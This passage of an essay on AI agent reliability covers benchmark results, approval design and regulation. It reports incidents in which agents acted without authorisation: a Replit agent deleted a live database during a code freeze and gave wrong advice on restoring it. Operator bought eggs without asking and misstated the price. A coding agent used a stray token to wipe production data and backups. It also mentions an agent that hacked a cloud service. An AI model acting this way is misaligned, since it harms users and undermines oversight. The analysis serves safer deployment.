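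Rules about behaviour transfer better than accident rates. A careful assistant would not hack a server or agree to a sponsorship that nobody had requested, and a developer can test for both without accident statistics. But these rules cover only mistakes that somebody has thought of. The Cruise accident, in which a pedestrian ended up under the car, shows that a machine can fail in a situation that a person would handle without being told how.

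Compulsory insurance would help pay the victims of such failures, and the claims would gradually create a record of them. Insurers would have trouble setting the first premiums because they would lack the data they have for cars, where they can draw on decades of claims and a good idea of how far people drive. A legislature that wanted comparable evidence about agents could require companies to report how many tasks of each kind their agents complete, as well as the accidents. California collects mileage from companies that test automated cars, but the federal crash-reporting rules do not require it, so researchers still have no national record for comparing the companies' crash rates.

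## What current AI agents achieve and the conditions set for letting them act

Because there are no shared records of AI agents' tasks and accidents, most evidence about their reliability comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Benchmarks can show that an agent can do a job, but they are much weaker evidence that people should let it do the job without asking first. Three well-documented accidents help explain why.

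### The same task, five times

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The 165 research tasks from GAIA require an agent to browse the web and handle files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

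The researchers divide reliability into four dimensions. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes with reworded instructions, broken tools and changes in data format. Predictability is whether its confidence matches its success, and safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm that does. To measure these, they ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was.

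In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the most accurate agent completed 80% of its tasks and the least accurate 16.7%. Overall reliability, which averages the scores for consistency, predictability and robustness, ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers conclude that reliability is improving much more slowly than accuracy.

However, the two scales are hard to compare. Every agent scored at least 0.84 for robustness, which leaves little room for improvement. An agent that fails a task five times out of five also counts as perfectly consistent. The least accurate agent got more consistent results than ten of the other 14, mostly because it failed so regularly.

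The separate scores are more useful to someone deciding whether to let an agent act. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the result is always the same and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. The most accurate agent averaged 0.85. With five attempts per task, a four-to-one split between success and failure, in either direction, scores 0.36 and a three-to-two split scores 0.04, so an average of 0.85 means that between 16% and 23% of tasks had mixed results. A firm that tries each task once and sees the agent succeed therefore can't be sure that it would succeed again.

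The same agent was also poor at recognising its own failures. Given one task it had completed and one it had failed, it was more confident about the completed one only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. A clinic could not safely rely on such an agent to flag difficult prescription renewals for a doctor. The agent with the best overall reliability reached 75%.

On safety, the most accurate agent followed the rules in 99% of tasks, and the worst agent did so in 67%. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Most violations were not severe, but an agent that breaks a rule in 1% of tasks and does 50 tasks a week will break one about every two weeks. Another AI model judged what counted as a violation, so these figures contain some errors.

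Rabanser and colleagues want requirements to rise with autonomy, and suggest that firms could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves its trial. They do not say what those scores should be. It would be hard to choose them from results on 26 airline tasks and 165 research questions, and companies have since released stronger models.

### Longer tasks at lower odds

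METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it is predicted to succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon as the length at which it is predicted to succeed 80% of the time. The estimates come from more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

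In February 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of completing tasks about 14 and a half hours long and an 80% chance of completing tasks about one hour long. METR corrected an error in its calculations the next month, so the exact figures are out of date, but the gap between them is large. METR assumes that the odds of success fall along a smooth curve as tasks get longer. Extending the curve through those two points to a 99% chance of success gives a task length of under ten seconds.

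That last figure can't be taken literally. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. But an agent that finishes a day's work half the time is little reassurance to a clinic that needs an error rate below 1%.

The longer horizon has also become harder to measure. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described even its expanded task set as nearly saturated, meaning the best agents could do almost all of the tasks.

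METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate was about 50%, but a firm that could identify the first group in advance might let the agent handle those tasks alone.

Time horizons don't measure the harm an agent does when it fails. An agent that runs out of time on a METR task has usually damaged nothing, and the tasks are self-contained with clear criteria for success. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it assessed all of their work instead of relying on automated tests. A long time horizon is good evidence that an agent can write a program, but it doesn't show what the agent will do if it gets stuck halfway and has access to somebody's password.

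### A database, a dozen eggs and another database

In each of three accidents, an agent had the technical means to do something that its user had not authorised:

| | What the user wanted | What the agent had access to | Missing safeguard | Could the harm be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | No changes during a code freeze | The live database | A barrier between test data and live data | Yes, the user recovered the data |
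| Operator, February 2025 | A search for cheap eggs | A saved credit card | A confirmation step that the agent could not skip | The user found out only after the charge |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A routine job in a test environment | A password-like token for the whole hosting account | A narrower token, and a delay before deletion | The data came back, but the lost weekend did not |

The Replit user, a software entrepreneur named Jason Lemkin, had told the company's coding agent not to change anything, but it deleted his production database, the one a live service depends on. His instruction was the only thing protecting it. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then told him restoring an earlier version would not work, but he recovered the data himself. The agent had both acted wrongly and given wrong advice, and if Lemkin had relied on that advice, he might have given up on data that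 still existed.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Tom's Hardware reports that the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones. Fortune reports that it also improved its system for restoring data and built a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases gives the most protection, because it works even when an agent ignores an instruction.

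Operator was an early OpenAI agent that used a web browser much as a person would. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. To let it search, he logged in to grocery services where he had saved his credit cards. While he was away from his computer, it bought a dozen for $13.19, or $31.43 with fees and a tip. He learned of the purchase from an alert on his phone, according to his account in the NZ Herald.

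OpenAI's safeguard was that Operator was supposed to ask for confirmation before any purchase, and the company admitted that Operator had failed to do so. The safeguard was weak because it relied on the agent itself to recognise that it was about to buy something and stop. Fowler also found that Operator misreported the total as $19.68, so if it had asked him to approve that figure, he would have approved the wrong price.

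PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a login problem while working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found a token in an unrelated file and used it to send a single command to the hosting company, Railway. The command deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* by PocketOS's founder, Crane.

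TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* recounts that the agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. Whether or not that was the real reason, the command would not have damaged live data if the token had worked only in that environment. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and says Railway never warned him it could delete data.

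Railway disputes part of this. In the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab maintains that Railway already offered narrower tokens but concedes that it did not make clear which one to choose. Railway also gave people who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to reverse the deletion, while commands sent directly by software took effect immediately. It has since extended the delay to those commands. Because the website already had this delay, a court would have ready evidence that Railway could reasonably have designed the rest of its service differently.

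Railway recovered the data within days, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). By then PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane had spent Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records and emails while their customers arrived to collect cars.

Nobody had approved the harmful step in any of these cases, so none of them shows a reviewer trusting a machine too much. Rabanser and colleagues argue that their tests could have given early warning of the Replit and Operator failures. That is believable for Operator, because a developer can test how often an agent pays without asking. The PocketOS accident would be harder to predict by testing a model, because it also depended on a token that someone had left in a file and on how a hosting company handled deletions.

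### What companies let agents do unasked

OpenAI still relies partly on the agent to ask before acting. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, quotes the company as saying that ChatGPT will request permission before "taking actions with real-world consequences, like making a purchase", and that it has trained the system to refuse high-risk tasks such as bank transfers. Refusing transfers is a stronger protection than asking first, at least when the training works. But Operator had a very similar rule about purchases, and it still bought Fowler's eggs without asking him.

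A spending limit doesn't require the agent to recognise anything. If Fowler had given Operator a payment card with a $20 limit, the card company would have declined the payment however the agent had interpreted his request, but a $19 purchase he didn't want would still have gone through.

Railway now enforces more of its controls where an agent can't get around them through persuasion. A user who connects an agent through the company's newer interface chooses which projects the agent can reach, and the connection uses short-lived tokens that are not stored on the user's computer. Railway's own agent has to present destructive changes for review before they take effect. An agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to use, so Abdelwahab's claim that the new interface's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

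Pan and colleagues sensibly suggest that a firm should describe an agent's work as carefully as it would for a junior employee, but restrict its access as if it were "an untrusted service account". The description covers when the agent should stop and ask, and the restrictions still apply if it doesn't. Pan and colleagues would also count it as a success if an agent recognises that it lacks the information to continue and passes the task to a person. Most benchmarks would score that as a failure, which gives developers a reason to build agents that guess.

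Anthropic's switch from manual approval to an automated check for its coding agent makes sense if the check catches more than users did. But Anthropic then takes over a decision that users used to make, so it should find it harder to blame them when the check misses something.

Firms can also extend an agent's permissions in stages, as Utah is doing with its prescription chatbot. A trial should repeat the same tasks, because an agent that succeeds at a task today may fail at it tomorrow. It should also give the agent the permissions it will have later, because PocketOS's agent, for example, could have performed perfectly in a trial on a computer with no stray tokens.

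### Singapore's framework

Singapore has published the most detailed government guidance on these choices. Its digital ministry, MDDI, announced the guidance in January 2026 in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Firms can choose whether to follow it, but they remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

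The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), recommends that firms limit the risks in advance, make particular people accountable, test and monitor their agents, and tell users what the agents can do. It distinguishes an agent's autonomy (how freely it can decide what to do) from its "action-space" (which systems it can reach and whether it can change them or only read them). At PocketOS the action-space was the larger problem, because an agent that could only read the live database could have made the same bad decision without deleting anything.

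IMDA describes four levels of human involvement. A person may approve every action, approve significant steps such as any payment, approve only critical steps such as deleting a database or paying more than a set amount, or observe and perhaps audit the results later. At the first level the agent only advises. At the middle two it advises on some steps and acts on the rest, so a firm has to decide which steps need approval. IMDA suggests requiring it for high-stakes and irreversible ones.

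The framework recognises that nobody can continuously watch every agent in a large organisation, and it warns that automation bias becomes a bigger concern as agents improve. It therefore recommends auditing the human reviewers too, for instance by tracking how often they overrule an agent and how long they take to respond. Such an audit would quickly identify the doctor who spends four seconds on each renewal, but it would not show how many errors he missed.

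### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will be binding, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include software for hiring and judging whether people can repay loans, and many medical devices. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. General booking and coding agents will often fall outside Article 14 unless someone intends them for a high-risk use.

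Developers of high-risk systems will have to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. A separate article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

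None of this requires a person to approve each action. A person may also be too late to stop an agent, since Crane would have had nine seconds to press a stop button. Reversing the output would have helped him more, but that was possible only because Railway could recover the data.

Article 14 mentions automation bias, but requires only that developers enable overseers to remain aware of it, which may not help them catch more errors. The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features. In most such cases, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If two reviewers each caught 40% of the wrong matches and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch 64%. In practice, they would probably miss many of the same errors, so the gain would be smaller.

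### Whether anyone sets an error rate

Neither Singapore's framework nor the AI Act sets a maximum error rate for agents. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which developers must state in the instructions, but it does not define "appropriate". The FDA set far more specific thresholds for the diabetic eye test because everyone could agree on what the test was for and what counted as a mistake.

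Under a single error limit for a general-purpose agent, a badly named file and a deleted database would each count as one error. A regulator or a firm could instead set limits for particular actions, such as no more than one unauthorised deletion in 10,000 tasks. Showing that an agent meets this limit would take about 30,000 tests with no unauthorised deletions, by the rule of three. Making deletions reversible would be cheaper for most firms.

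That works best for mistakes that people notice. PocketOS knew within minutes that its database was gone, so a 48-hour delay would have been long enough. The patient with arthritis might take naproxen for a week before she started bleeding, so no one would have had a reason to cancel the renewal during the first two days. Where errors stay hidden, a firm needs either a low error rate or a reviewer who will find them.

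### When approval protects the user

Crane wants hosting companies to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone, such as a text message or a box where a person types the name of the volume. This would probably have saved his database. People miss most dangerous commands when they come in a long series of routine requests, but a message about deleting a live database would be rare and alarming.

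The wording of the request would matter a great deal. The agent's command identified the volume only by a code beginning 3d2c42fb. If Railway had used only that code when asking Crane whether to delete the volume, he might have assumed, as the agent apparently did, that it belonged to the test environment, and approved the deletion. His approval would not have protected the data, but it would have allowed Cursor and Railway to blame him. A message that identified the live database and gave the number of bookings in it would have let him make an informed decision. The hosting company should take those facts from its own records, because an agent that has misunderstood the situation will describe it wrongly.

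An approval step protects users when it appears rarely, concerns something they can judge, and describes what is about to happen. If it appears fifty times a day or concerns something only an engineer would understand, it mainly shifts responsibility back to them. Courts could take the same view when dividing blame, and give little weight to a user's click if the company knew that hardly anyone refused.

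Even a well-designed approval request protects the user better than it protects other people. Fowler would have refused to pay $31 for eggs because it was his money. Alice, whose booking agent hacked a cloud service to get her into a popular class, might have said yes if the agent had asked whether it could use "another way" to retrieve her details, but nobody would have asked the owner of the cloud service. Developers and deployers therefore need to block some actions even if the user approves them.
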